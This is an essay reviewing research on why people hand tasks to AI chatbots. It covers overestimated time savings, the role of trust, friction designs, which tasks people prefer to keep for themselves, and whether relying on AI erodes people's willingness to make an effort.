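People may overuse chatbots as they overuse reminders. *The efficiency-gain illusion* reports three preregistered studies with 2,691 participants in total. Sunny Yu and colleagues tested whether people use AI on tasks so simple that it can hardly help.

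The 24 tasks came in pairs, with an easy version and a harder one. In one pair, the easy version was to add 27 and 56, and the harder one was to add seven numbers. In another, the easy version was to find one other word for "enjoy", and the harder one was to find five. Even the harder versions took less than five minutes.

In Study 1, 498 people each did four tasks with an optional chatbot just below the answer box, and they used it on 47% of the tasks. A separate group only read the tasks and said whether they would prefer to do them alone or with AI. They chose AI for 33%. On the easy versions, the figures were 38% and 20%. Almost nobody in that group said they would want AI to find another word for "enjoy", but 54% of the people who did that task used the chatbot.

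Yu and colleagues conclude that people don't realise how much they use AI, but the two figures measure slightly different things. The 33% is a preference about how to complete a task, while the 47% includes anyone who typed at least one prompt, even if they already had an answer and wanted to check it. The chatbot was also right in front of the participants, and one person in a later study said they used AI "because it was there".

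### Two illusions

In Study 2, 600 people predicted how much time and effort the tasks would take, and half of them compared working alone with using AI. Another 1,001 people were randomly assigned to work alone or to use the chatbot. Each effort score is the average of five ratings from 1 to 7, based on the same questionnaire as the 170 studies in the meta-analysis of unpleasant thinking.

| | Alone | With AI | Saving |
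|---|---|---|---|
| Expected time (seconds) | 99.0 | 43.3 | 55.7 |
| Actual time (seconds) | 93.7 | 86.2 | 7.5 |
| Expected effort | 2.66 | 1.76 | 0.90 |
| Actual effort | 2.36 | 1.74 | 0.62 |

People overestimate how much time AI will save them (the speedup illusion) and how much effort it will save them (the offloading illusion). They expected AI to save 55.7 seconds per task (from 99.0 to 43.3), but it saved only 7.5 seconds (from 93.7 to 86.2), a saving that could be due to chance. They expected it to save 0.90 points of effort (from 2.66 to 1.76), and it saved 0.62 (from 2.36 to 1.74).

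About 87% of the time savings people expected from AI did not occur, compared with 31% of the effort savings. People predicted their speed without AI well but thought they would be twice as fast with it as they were. They also predicted the effort of the AI-assisted task well but thought that working alone would be harder than it was.

So the chatbot saved people effort, even though it barely saved them time. On the two questions most directly about effort, how mentally demanding the task was and how hard people had to work, people reported nearly a point less effort with the chatbot. Yu and colleagues call AI use on such tasks inefficient, but somebody who dislikes effort and doesn't mind losing a few seconds may have chosen well. The chatbot also seems to have prevented some mistakes. The researchers discarded wrong or poor answers, which made up 4.7% of those from people working alone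 and 2.3% of those from people using AI.

Study 1 appears to contradict this, because people who used AI reported slightly more effort than those who didn't (2.11 versus 1.99). But participants chose whether to use it, and people who find a task hard are more likely to ask for help. Study 2 is a fairer comparison because it decided at random who used AI.

On the easy versions, people with AI took 70.2 seconds, compared with 60.2 for people working alone. The extra time went to writing prompts and reading replies, even though 41% of prompts across all the tasks were copies of the instructions. A faster model would hardly help, since the model took only about three seconds to respond in *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction*, an earlier study by the same team. One logic puzzle in that study took people almost two minutes longer with AI, although others had predicted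 that AI would save them more than two minutes. The chatbot tended to give long explanations that were hard to follow.

AI did speed up some of the longer tasks, saving people 89 seconds on a five-sentence review of a water bottle, for example. But they wrongly expected similar help with every task. They expected less from a human helper, thinking that a highly intelligent person would save them only about 11 seconds.

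The participants were crowdworkers, who take part in online studies for pay. They had no personal stake in the answers and may have wanted to finish quickly. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o, which newer models have long since surpassed. The tasks were also too trivial to give anyone much satisfaction, so the results are a better guide to how people handle small chores than to how they would handle a difficult essay or a question they care about.

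### One use leads to another

If people overestimate AI because they haven't used it enough, some practice should correct them. In Study 3, 592 people began with two tasks they had to do with AI, two they had to do alone, or a personality questionnaire. Everyone then did two easy tasks and could choose whether to use the chatbot.

People who had started with AI used it on 44.5% of the later tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had started alone. Yu and colleagues call this a carryover effect. People who had started alone were no less likely to use AI than those who had filled in the questionnaire instead, so the gap arose because using AI led people to use it more. Those who had started with AI were also less inclined to agree that the easy tasks were faster to do alone, even though working alone on them was faster on average.

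One participant explained the choice by saying they were already using the chatbot. This resembles what happened with reminders and needn't involve any belief about time. People who had been told to use AI might also have thought the researchers wanted them to continue, or might have learned how the chatbot worked. The effect appeared within a single session, so it isn't clear whether it would last until the next day.

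### Who uses it

In Study 1, 17.5% of people used AI on all four tasks and 20.7% on none. Yu and colleagues found no clear link between AI use and need for cognition (β = −0.07, p = 0.50), although people who score low on need for cognition should have used AI more if dislike of thinking explained the difference. People with favourable attitudes to AI did use it more (β = 0.26, p < 0.001).

The link between attitudes and AI use needs some caution. One of the four statements in that questionnaire is "I think I will use AI technology in the future", which is close to asking people whether they use AI. But the other three statements, including one about whether AI is good for humanity, also predicted use. People answered the questionnaire after doing the tasks, so a helpful chatbot could also have improved their opinion of AI.

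If people delegate because thinking is unpleasant, it is surprising that delegation was not linked to need for cognition. But adding 27 and 56 offers little to anyone who enjoys thinking, and a keen chess player may be as happy as anyone else to leave the sum to a machine. The result might be different for a task that is interesting as well as hard.

Need for cognition did predict how much time people expected help to save, but Yu and colleagues describe the direction of this result inconsistently. In the main text they write that need for cognition "positively predicts" the expected saving, which would mean that people who like thinking expected to save more. But they interpret the result as a sign that people who dislike thinking are more prone to the speedup illusion. The coefficient in the appendix is −5.41, which fits their interpretation, because higher scores mean that a person likes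 thinking more (they reversed the scores on the two statements about disliking it). "Positively" therefore appears to be a slip.

For each extra point on the five-point scale, the expected saving was about five seconds smaller, a modest difference compared with the average expected saving of 55.7 seconds. The analysis combined predictions about help from AI with predictions about help from another person, so the result may reflect how people feel about help in general. The analysis also measured only the expected saving, and someone who is slow at a task may be right to expect a large saving.

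The team's earlier study reported negative coefficients for the same two statements, one of which is "thinking is not my idea of fun". Those coefficients support the same interpretation if the team had already reversed the scores, and contradict it if they hadn't.

### Trusting the machine

*Thinking Less, Trusting More* surveyed 299 STEM students at five North American universities about their AI use and study habits, and also found a strong link between trust and use. Students whose trust in AI was one standard deviation higher scored 0.64 standard deviations higher on routine use. Students who enjoyed technology, accepted its risks and felt confident with computers also used AI more.

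In the reminder experiments, people with less confidence in their own memory offloaded more. The students who offloaded more were confident in their ability to use computers. Someone who doubts their ability to write essays and is comfortable using a chatbot has both reasons to delegate.

Students who used AI more also reported less reflection (−0.66), less critical thinking (−0.41) and less need to understand what they were learning (−0.21). The researchers modelled these differences as results of using AI. But they surveyed each student only once, and students who already cared little about understanding may have been more drawn to AI. That would support the idea that dislike of effort leads people to use it. But the need to understand, the closest of the three measures to need for cognition, had the weakest link with use.

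Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether trust makes people use AI. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, they showed 577 people an AI tool trying to draw ten diagrams and failing on one, three or five of them. Participants then bid real money to use the tool on new diagrams, and each success would earn them $0.50. The average bid was $0.27 after one failure, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five.

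The number of failures clearly affected the bids, but less than it would have if participants had only wanted to maximise their average earnings. For that goal, a tool that succeeds 90% of the time is worth up to $0.45 per attempt, and one that succeeds half the time is worth up to $0.25. The bids differed by only $0.06, instead of $0.20. Participants may have relied partly on what they already thought of AI, or doubted that they could write a good prompt. They had no option to draw the diagrams by hand, so the experiment shows that trust affects use, but not how people weigh trust against effort.

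### Making AI a little harder to use

If people use AI to save effort, a small obstacle should change how they use it. Two teams tested this using what designers call friction, a deliberate inconvenience meant to make people think.

In *Who Thinks First?*, Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026) had 398 people write a short essay about the four-day working week. One group had no AI, one had a standard chatbot that would write text from the start, and one had a chatbot that at first would only teach and discuss. This third chatbot would write for people once an AI classifier judged that their draft contained a position and an argument for it.

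| | Standard chatbot | Write first, then unlock |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts per person | 3.35 | 7.70 |
| Share of essay copied from AI | 47% | 27% |
| Minutes spent writing | 23.3 | 28.0 |
| Effort reported (1 to 7) | 4.47 | 5.15 |

People who faced the obstacle sent the AI more than twice as many prompts but copied much less. Of the 107 people in this group, 98 unlocked the writing feature, and only 46 of those used it. Once they had started the essay, many seem to have preferred to finish it themselves, perhaps with some advice.

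People who had to write first were about as satisfied with their essays as those with the standard chatbot, and there was no clear difference in how much in control they felt or how much the AI disrupted their writing. They also didn't report clearly more frustration, despite the extra effort. In the meta-analysis of 170 studies, frustration was 0.85 of a point higher for each extra point of effort, which would mean a rise of almost 0.6 of a point here. The essay study may have been too small to detect such a rise, but effort may also feel less unpleasant when people are developing their own argument.

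It isn't clear that people had to think first for the obstacle to work. Another 94 people were meant to get the writing feature after a delay based on somebody else's progress, regardless of what they had written themselves. They copied 25% of their essays from AI, about the same as those who had to write first. But 34 of them submitted their essays without ever getting the feature, 14 because of a faulty timer. This must have reduced the group's copying. Su and colleagues also recruited this group separately, so it may have differed in other ways.

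The standard chatbot didn't save people much time, incidentally. They spent 23.3 minutes writing, compared with 22.6 for people with no AI at all.

In *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026) tried a more demanding obstacle. They had 297 people write two workplace briefs with AI. For the first brief, about half had to go through two sets of questions before the AI would write a draft. One set was about the purpose and the reader, and the other was about how to divide up the task.

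The questions led to somewhat better briefs, according to both human raters and an AI judge, but writing one took 27.8 minutes instead of 16.4. People also felt less in control, found the work more demanding and rated the AI as less helpful, even though their briefs were better.

For the second brief, nobody had to answer the questions. The people who had answered them before still gave the AI clearer instructions and wrote slightly better briefs, but they no longer spent extra time. Both groups took about 11 minutes. Many people in both groups made little effort, even though the five best briefs would each earn a £20 bonus. About 37% of those who had answered the questions, and 44% of those who hadn't, pasted in much of the task's wording as a prompt.

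Su's chatbot may have bothered people less because they could talk to it from the start, and it added only about five minutes to the writing. Kewenig's participants had to answer questions before they got a draft, which added more than eleven minutes. Neither team let people turn the obstacle off, and Su's team also stopped participants from pasting in text from other chatbots. Outside an experiment, somebody who finds a chatbot annoying can open another one. People who rate an AI as less helpful seem especially likely to switch, even if that AI improves their work.

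### Effort, habit and trust

Dislike of effort seems to explain which tasks people hand to AI better than it explains which people use AI more. In Yu's first study, people used AI on 57% of the harder tasks and 38% of the easy ones. Dislike of effort can't explain all of that difference, because harder tasks also take longer and leave more room for mistakes. How much people generally enjoy thinking made no clear difference to how much they used AI.

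Expected effort adds to this, since people overestimated how hard it would be to work alone. In Study 3, people who believed a task would take more effort alone were more likely to have used AI. But they reported this belief after choosing, so it may have been partly a justification. The reminder experiments are stronger evidence that beliefs matter, because researchers changed people's confidence and their choices changed too.

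In Yu's studies, habit affected the use of AI about as much as the difficulty of the task did. Starting with AI raised later use by 17 percentage points compared with starting alone. If that effect lasted for months, people who had to use AI at work might go on using it at home, even for things they could easily do themselves. None of these experiments ran long enough to test this.

Trust is harder to compare with the others. It predicts who uses AI, and people are less willing to pay for a tool after seeing it fail. But trust only gives people a reason to think AI will do a task well, and they still need a reason not to do it themselves. For the crowdworkers, that reason was often time. Both those who used AI and those who didn't commonly said they had chosen the faster way.

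Yu's team could test this with Ngai and Gilbert's training. People would predict how long a sum would take with and without AI, try both, see the actual times and then choose for the next few sums. If most of them stopped using the chatbot, they had mainly been trying to save time. If they kept asking it to add 27 and 56 after learning that this was slower, they could no longer be doing it to save time, and a dislike of effort would be a more likely reason.

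## Which tasks do people want to keep for themselves?

Few people would mind a machine adding 27 and 56 for them, but they might mind it writing their diary or a letter of condolence. The experiments on small chores can't show which tasks people want to keep for themselves, so most of the evidence comes from surveys, which record what people want rather than what they do.

People may keep a task because they enjoy it, because it expresses something about them, as a wedding speech does, or because they doubt that AI will do it well. People who make the same choice today for different reasons may make different choices in ten years. Someone who books their own flights because a chatbot once got the date wrong may stop when chatbots no longer make such mistakes, while someone who likes comparing routes can carry on however good chatbots get.

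### From packing lists to diaries

Wheeler and colleagues surveyed 289 American adults between April and July 2026. Each person rated nine tasks picked at random from a list of 45, one from each of nine areas of life. For each task, they said how much of it they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it, from 0 (none) to 4 (all).

| Area | Average | Examples of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 | Booking flights, making a packing list |
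| Communication | 2.37 | Drafting messages, scheduling appointments |
| Learning | 2.26 | Practising a language, making flashcards |
| Household | 2.09 | Finding recipes, planning repairs |
| Personal finance | 2.07 | Budgeting, cancelling subscriptions |
| Workplace | 1.96 | Claiming expenses, reviewing job applicants |
| Physical health | 1.95 | Interpreting symptoms, planning workouts |
| Creative work | 1.93 | Writing stories, designing games |
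| Mental health | 1.51 | Keeping a journal, finding ways to cope with stress |

People wanted no AI at all in 16% of the ratings and wanted AI to do everything in 15%. They most often wanted no AI for mental health, at 32% of the ratings.

The order doesn't seem to closely match how enjoyable the tasks are. Creative work ranks almost level with a group of tasks that includes claiming expenses. Learning is near the top, perhaps because people pictured AI making flashcards or acting as a tutor. Each area covers only five tasks, so choosing different tasks could have changed the order.

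Trust was the strongest predictor of what people wanted to hand over. With the other attitudes in the survey held constant, people wanted 0.47 of a point more automation for each extra point of trust in AI, on a five-point scale. They wanted 0.16 of a point more if they had used AI for the task before, 0.07 more for each extra point of expected savings, and 0.08 less for each extra point of worry that life would become less exciting or fulfilling.

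On these figures, someone who trusts AI completely would want 1.9 points more automation than someone who doesn't trust it at all. Someone extremely worried about fulfilment would want only 0.3 points less than someone with no such worry. This comparison may overstate how much trust matters, because people rated their trust after saying how much they would hand over and may have made the two answers match. The participants were also already fairly keen on AI, and more than half used a chatbot at least once a day.

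The closest measure of enjoyment in these results is worry about fulfilment. It is a poor substitute, because a keen cook may see no threat in an AI system that finds recipes and leaves the cooking to them. The survey also asked people how they felt about performing each task they had done before, and those who wanted little or no AI could give "I enjoy doing this task myself" as a reason, but Wheeler and colleagues report no results for either question.

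There is even less evidence about self-expression. People who thought a task's results affected their long-term well-being or identity wanted about as much automation as anyone else. But the question they answered combined well-being with identity, and a budget, for example, can affect someone's well-being without expressing anything about them. The question was also about a task's results, not about doing the task.

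Of the people open to using AI, about two thirds described some kind of help or collaboration, and nearly half wanted it to do the task itself (a quarter described both). One person wanted it to act "autonomously, but I want to approve and review major changes". Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often want to keep the final decision, but only 9% of the answers explicitly asked for review, approval or some other form of control. Keeping the final decision may not preserve much thinking, since approving an itinerary takes far less thought than planning one.

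### What workers would give up

Enjoyment did correlate with people's preferences in a larger survey of paid work. In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) asked 1,500 American workers about 844 tasks from their own occupations. On average, workers wanted more than a moderate amount of automation for 46% of the tasks. They tended to want less automation for tasks they enjoyed (a correlation of −0.28) and for tasks where they feared losing their jobs (−0.22).

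Both correlations are modest. Enjoyment accounts for only about 8% of the variation in how the tasks rank. Even that may be too high, because the survey had workers consider their enjoyment and job security just before giving their ratings.

Workers who were open to automating a task said in 69% of cases that they wanted to free up time for more valuable work. They called the task repetitive in 47% of cases and stressful in 26%. Saving time also mattered to the crowdworkers in the previous section, who often said they had chosen the faster way. The workers' answers may not show what people would want without a job, because people with no other work waiting have less need to save time.

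When Shao and colleagues asked workers how they imagined using AI, 28% expressed fears or other negative feelings. Of these, 45% doubted its accuracy or reliability, 23% feared that it would replace them, and 16% thought it lacked human qualities. The most common complaint, distrust, therefore came from only about one worker in eight. The interviews date from early 2025, and AI has improved since then, so some of those doubts may be out of date.

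People in arts, design and media were the most reluctant, and wanted more than moderate automation for only 17% of their tasks. One was happy for AI to make the workflow less tedious but insisted on "No content creation". Another used it for research but said, "I create my design by myself." Both seem to want to express themselves through their work. A third said they would never use AI to replace artists, which could equally be a concern about artists' incomes.

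Workers are more willing to hand over tasks that seem pointless. For *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?* (2026), Ghia, Ranjit and colleagues had 202 workers rate 171 tasks on statements such as "If I stopped doing this task, nothing important would change." When a task's pointlessness rating was one standard deviation higher, workers' desire to automate it was 0.39 points higher on a five-point scale. Drafting legal documents tended to seem pointless, while planning fundraising events didn't. Both take thought, so workers don't seem to be judging tasks only by how hard they are. But the study didn't measure effort, so it can't show whether pointlessness or effort matters more.

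The survey also had no question about whether workers would rather drop these tasks altogether. A task that makes no difference is like the essay that is no longer required, and workers would probably drop it if no employer insisted on it.

Workers may not get to keep the tasks they like. *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used the same 171 tasks and found that workers associated those most exposed to AI with more creativity, happiness and freedom. A task counts as exposed if AI could plausibly do it or speed it up a lot, whether or not any employer has handed it over. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports a similar pattern for whole occupations. In estimates from 2013, the risk of automation was greatest in jobs with less satisfaction and meaning. In estimates from 2023, the risk is slightly higher in jobs with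 more satisfaction and meaning, though the relationship is weak.

### What is enjoyment worth?

Managers often decide who does which task, and may have to choose between a better result and a happier worker. In *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work*, Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues (2026) had 800 people act as managers assigning projects to either a human worker or an AI system.

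For each project, participants saw how much more or less accurate the human would be than the AI. They also saw how much the human would enjoy the project compared with their usual work, from −100 (much less) to 100 (much more). Each participant made 63 choices. The researchers then fitted a model in which the chance of choosing the human rises with

a + b₁ × (human accuracy − AI accuracy) + b₂ × enjoyment,

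where a is any general leaning towards the human or the AI, and b₁ and b₂ are the weights people gave to accuracy and enjoyment. The exchange rate is b₁ / b₂, the number of enjoyment points that count as much as one point of accuracy. Among the 200 people who knew nothing about the importance of each project, it was 3.46.

Suppose the AI would get 90% of a project right and the human 80%. To make up for those 10 points, the human would have to enjoy the project about 35 points more than their usual work (10 × 3.46). If they would enjoy it 50 points more, the model favours the human. If they would enjoy it only 20 points more, it favours the AI. (This example leaves out a.)

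The other 600 participants also saw whether the stakes of each project were low, medium or high. The last two columns below follow from the exchange rates and again leave out a.

| Stakes | Exchange rate | Enjoyment needed to offset a 10-point AI lead | Largest AI lead that full enjoyment (100) can offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2.96 | 30 | 34 |
| Medium | 4.03 | 40 | 25 |
| High | 6.11 | 61 | 16 |

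People cared more about sparing the worker something unpleasant than about giving them something pleasant. When the stakes were unspecified, people took a project away from a human who was 10 points more accurate than the AI if the work would cause the human about 30 points of displeasure. They gave a project to a human who was 10 points less accurate only if the work would bring the human about 40 points of pleasure. The same difference appeared at medium and high stakes, but wasn't clear at low stakes.

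These people were deciding what an imaginary worker would do, so they could be considerate without giving anything up. Somebody choosing their own work might give more weight to their enjoyment, or might hand over an enjoyable task anyway because they were tired. The worker in the experiment also always had another job to do, so the choice was never between work and free time.

The exchange rate also depends on the scales, since enjoyment ran from −100 to 100 but the accuracy gaps ran only from −35 to 35. Someone who weighted the two full ranges equally would have an exchange rate of about 2.9, close to the figure for low stakes. The rise in the rate as the stakes increase is therefore more informative than the figure of 3.46. That rise also matches the earlier model of doing, delegating or dropping a task, where w corresponds to the stakes.

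Collins and colleagues gave the same choices to 21 language models. When the stakes were low, 17 of the models gave enjoyment more weight than people did. When the stakes were high, even the greatest possible enjoyment wouldn't have outweighed a small lead in accuracy for 11 of the 21. Workers with an AI manager might therefore keep pleasant jobs only when little depends on them.

### What people do with ChatGPT in their own time

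As mentioned earlier, more than 70% of ChatGPT messages are not about work, up from 53% (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, *How People Use ChatGPT*, 2025). Work messages also increased, but more slowly.

Newer figures from OpenAI are similar. *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the share of requests unrelated to work rose from 48.4% in July 2024 to 67.8% in September 2026. OpenAI has enlarged its sample and recalculated the earlier months, so the difference between 70% and 67.8% doesn't necessarily mean that private use has fallen. Both sets of figures leave out company accounts, and the newer ones also leave out OpenAI's coding agent, so both understate use at work.

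But private use isn't always free of outside demands. In Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, a study of 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations that American adults shared with researchers, questions about schoolwork fell by half over the winter break and declined again in summer, so the students were evidently not asking purely out of curiosity.

It is harder to tell how much of the remaining use replaces thinking. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, gives these shares for September 2026:

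- **Practical guidance (28.1%).** This includes tutoring, how-to advice, and questions about health and fitness. A gardener who asks why the tomatoes have black spots, and then spends an afternoon trying out remedies, is using AI to feed an interest. One who has it plan the whole garden has handed over much of the thinking.
- **Writing (21.4%).** Having AI write a birthday message replaces some thought about the person. But UNU, the United Nations University, notes that two thirds of writing requests ask ChatGPT to edit, translate or otherwise change the user's own text.
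- **Images and other media (8.8%, up from 2.0%).** Most people who ask for a picture of their dog as an astronaut would never have painted one, so AI replaces little effort here.

Playing with the chatbot itself is rare. UNU puts games and role-play at 0.4% of messages.

OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) also separates requests for information from requests to produce something. This comes closer to measuring delegation than the division between work and leisure does, but the request for the astronaut dog would still count as producing something. A better measure would track people's hobbies as well as their messages. If amateur gardeners who use AI then read, experiment and argue with other gardeners more, AI is probably strengthening their interest.

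### Wishes and behaviour

People's wishes and their use of AI don't always match. Wheeler and colleagues found that people wanted automation least in mental health. Yet Rutgers University found that emotional support was the most common kind of health conversation with ChatGPT, at 20% of them. These findings may be compatible, because someone can talk to a chatbot about a bad day without wanting it to take charge of their feelings. Among people open to using AI for emotional distress, 92% described wanting help or collaboration.

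People also check AI less than their distrust might suggest. In the Rutgers study, only about one political conversation in 450 included a request for evidence, and users introduced an outside source in about one in 280. Some may have checked the answers elsewhere, which the conversations wouldn't show. But people who say they keep a task for themselves because AI makes mistakes may be less careful once they start using it.

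The mismatch can go the other way too. Shao and colleagues found that the ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation accounted for only 1.26% of the use of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. This is weak evidence that people don't act on their wishes, because some occupations are small and early users of Claude were not typical workers. The strength of a wish also doesn't show how much people would pay. People wanted to automate travel more than anything else, but the median amount they would pay for a travel task was $5, compared with $15 for a workplace task. The chatbot experiments also showed that people use AI more than they say they would, so a stated wish to keep a task may not last once a chatbot is readily available.

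### Which reasons would survive better AI?

Distrust of AI's abilities should weaken as the systems improve. In the survey by Wheeler and colleagues, average trust in AI was 3.02 out of 5, and the average wish for automation was 2.06 out of 4. The survey can't establish whether greater trust directly increases the wish to automate. If it does, a rough calculation suggests that complete trust would raise the average wish to about 3, or "a lot", and people would still want to keep part of the typical task.

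Some objections to using AI would remain even if it made fewer mistakes. A person may suspect that an AI system serves the company that sells it, or may want sympathy from somebody who has also lost a parent.

Enjoyment can outlast distrust of AI as a reason for keeping a task, because a better AI system doesn't make gardening less pleasant. But where the result matters, the better AI gets, the more quality people give up by doing the task themselves. In the experiment with managers, even the greatest possible enjoyment could offset an AI lead of only 16 points when the stakes were high. Enjoyment is therefore a secure reason mainly for keeping tasks where a poor result matters little. An amateur astronomer can go on looking for comets, but a doctor who loves reading scans may lose that work once AI is much more accurate.

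Self-expression ought to be the most durable reason to keep a task. A wedding speech written by an AI system isn't the speaker's own, however good it is, and people value things more when they have made them themselves. But they may settle for looking like the author. Wheeler and colleagues cite a study of AI ghostwriting in which people didn't feel the text was theirs but still named themselves as its authors.

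If AI improved, people would still fear losing their jobs, and would probably fear it more, but not if they no longer needed to earn a living. A professional illustrator who refuses to use AI today may distrust it, worry about her income, enjoy drawing and want the pictures to be her own. If AI became reliable and her income were secure, she would go on drawing only if she enjoyed it enough or still wanted the pictures to be her own. The surveys offer the least evidence about those two reasons.

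## Does using AI make people less willing to make an effort?

An illustrator who no longer needs the money may go on drawing because she enjoys it, but her enjoyment may not last. She presumably came to like difficult drawings over time, perhaps because her effort brought praise and better pictures. If she leaves the difficult parts to an AI system for a few years, she may no longer want to do them. The model of doing, delegating or dropping a task left out this kind of change in what people want to do.

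### Rats that learned to work

Learned industriousness is the theory that effort becomes rewarding in itself after reward has repeatedly followed it. Eisenberger (1992), in *Learned Industriousness*, likened the feeling of effort to other signals that come before a reward. A dog that hears a tin opener before every meal gets excited at the sound. Similarly, if hard work keeps leading to food, money or praise, the feeling of working hard takes on some of their appeal. Hull's law of less work rules this out, because it treats the unpleasantness of effort as fixed.

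The early evidence came largely from rats. In a 1967 experiment that Eisenberger describes, some rats got food for every trip down a runway and others only for every 15th trip. All of them then learned to press a lever that produced food with every press. When the lever stopped producing food, the rats that had made 15 trips for each reward kept pressing it more than the others did.

Those rats might just have learned that food takes patience. So Eisenberger's team made one group of rats press a lever harder than another group, but just as often. Later, the rats that had pressed harder ran more in a runway that no longer provided food. In another experiment, rats chose between a stiff lever that gave two pellets and a light one that gave one. Rats that then had to run five round trips for each piece of food chose the stiff lever more often afterwards, and still did so 12 sessions later. Rats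 that had run only one round trip for each piece, or had got the food free, didn't change. All the rats already knew how much food each lever gave, so Eisenberger concluded that the ones that had worked harder had come to mind effort less.

Children behaved similarly. Second and third graders could copy nonsense words for a larger sum of money or do nothing for a smaller one. Over several days, the experimenters paid some of them for doing well at demanding counting, memory and matching tasks, and paid others for easier versions. The children given the demanding tasks then chose copying more often than before, while those given the easier versions didn't.

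An experiment on cheating comes closest to the choice that AI offers. Asking a chatbot usually isn't cheating, but both are ways to get an answer without the work. In the experiment, college students solved hard problems, easy problems or none, then tried anagrams that were almost impossible in the time allowed. After each anagram, they saw the answer and recorded whether they had found it themselves. Most students cheated, but those who had solved the hard problems made fewer false claims.

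People also learn which situations reward effort. In one study, students alternated between two experimenters. One asked them to find five differences between each pair of cartoons, and the other asked for only one. The students later wrote longer and better essays when the more demanding experimenter set the topic. So an accountant who gets used to having AI do the work at the office might still practise the cello seriously at home. But training on three kinds of task carried over to an essay better than the same amount of training on one kind. If getting used to ease carries over in the same way, a chatbot that helps with many kinds of task could affect people's effort more widely than a calculator does.

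### What easy success might teach

Eisenberger's theory also predicts that rewarding people for easy work makes low effort more attractive and high effort somewhat less so. He was writing 30 years before ChatGPT, but a student who uses it to write an essay in ten minutes and gets a good mark is in much the situation he describes.

AI could also stop hard work from being rewarded. Suppose a student enjoys writing essays because hard work used to earn better marks than classmates got. To illustrate with invented numbers, say the student's pleasure in writing an essay is 5 and their dislike of the effort is 3 on the same scale. Classmates now get the same marks with AI, so the extra work earns nothing. If each unrewarded essay reduces the pleasure by a fifth, it falls to 4, then 3.2, then 2.56. After the third essay, the pleasure is less than the dislike, so the student would no longer write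 one for its own sake. A student who also enjoys the ideas would lose less pleasure.

On a simple theory of learning, people lose their taste for effort when their effort goes unrewarded. A student who has AI write their essays never makes an unrewarded effort, so the taste could survive unused. On Eisenberger's version, marks earned with little effort would also wear it away.

The theory suggests that children have more to lose than adults. A 50-year-old has had decades of often being rewarded for effort. A child who starts using a chatbot at eight may never build up that history, and so may never learn to like hard work. No experiment has followed children for long enough to test this.

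### Paying adults to try hard

Most of Eisenberger's evidence came from his own team. In *Rewarding cognitive effort increases the intrinsic value of mental labor*, Clay, Mlynski and colleagues (2022) tested the theory on adults. In the laboratory, 121 students spent about 15 minutes on the N-back, the letter-memory task described earlier, and received up to 60 cents after each block. For one group, the payment rose with the difficulty of the block and with how hard the student was trying, which the researchers judged from changes in heartbeat. The other group got random amounts.

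Everyone then did 50 addition problems, choosing from five levels of difficulty. The easiest used numbers from 1 to 3 and the hardest numbers from 7 to 35. The students knew they would get no more money and no feedback. Those who had earlier been paid for effort chose an average level of 3.10, compared with 2.87 for the others. The difference was only just statistically significant, and only after the researchers adjusted for how good people thought they were at maths.

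Clay and colleagues then ran five online experiments with 1,457 people, in which payment depended only on the difficulty of the block. Two of the five found a clear effect. The combined effect was d = 0.22 (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.33). With an effect of that size, a random person from the group that had been paid for effort would choose harder sums than one from the other group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if payment had made no difference.

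The people who chose harder sums did them about as accurately as others did at the same level, so they seem to have put in the work. But they made these choices within minutes of being paid for difficult tasks, and Clay and colleagues accept that they might have got into a brief habit of picking whatever had been paying. The study also didn't measure whether effort had become more pleasant. The payments may only have made people expect a reward, which is how *Training Willpower*, a review of such research, describes the process. In that case, the preference for effort should fade once people notice that no reward is coming. It didn't fade over the 50 sums, though these took only about 20 minutes.

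Other attempts to teach people to value effort have had weaker results. Lin and colleagues (2024) rewarded adults for effort and found limited evidence that they chose harder tasks once the rewards had stopped, and mixed evidence that they did so on an unrelated task. Brooker and Lo Iacono (2025) reanalysed the same data in *A Comment on "An Experimental Manipulation of the Value of Effort"* and got the same results, so a calculation error is unlikely to explain the weak effect.

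*An 8-week jump training did not boost effort value* (2026) tested a longer programme and found no reliable change in how much students valued physical effort, or in how much effort they chose to make on another task. This counts only partly against the theory, which predicts a change when effort is rewarded, not merely when people get used to it. In *Breaking Procrastination Down* (2026), people who had their task split into steps and received rewards said they enjoyed the effort more than a control group did (5.39 versus 4.67), although both groups thought they had worked about equally hard. The ratings were only about the rewarded task, so they don't show that the enjoyment would carry over to a new one.

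Adults can probably learn within an hour to choose slightly more effort, but nobody has shown that the change lasts. Clay and colleagues also suggest that people may have learned much of their dislike of effort. Schools and employers mostly reward success, and people fail more often at hard tasks, so effort comes to feel like a sign that they are about to fail. If that is right, AI would be reinforcing a dislike that many people learned long before they used it.

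### Ten minutes with a chatbot

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people on what happens when AI help stops. In the first, people had 15 fraction problems to solve, such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. One group had a chatbot for the first 12 problems and did the last three alone, while the other group worked alone throughout. The chatbot ran on GPT-5 and already had each solution, so people could get it by typing "answer?".

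People could skip any problem. Their pay didn't depend on their answers and mistakes carried no penalty, so Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a measure of persistence, meaning whether people continue with a difficult task when they can give up. Skipping can also reflect a lack of knowledge, because somebody who has forgotten how to divide fractions may skip a problem instead of guessing.

The second experiment also used fractions, and the third used reading questions from practice material for the SAT, an American college entrance exam. In one question, people read two short texts on whether esports are really sports and chose how the second author would answer the first. The table shows how people did on the final three problems, when nobody had AI.

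| | Experiment 1: fractions | Experiment 2: fractions | Experiment 3: reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 307 | 585 | 168 |
| Earlier problems with AI | 12 | 11 | 5 |
| Solved, after using AI | 57% | 71% | 76% |
| Solved, never had AI | 73% | 77% | 89% |
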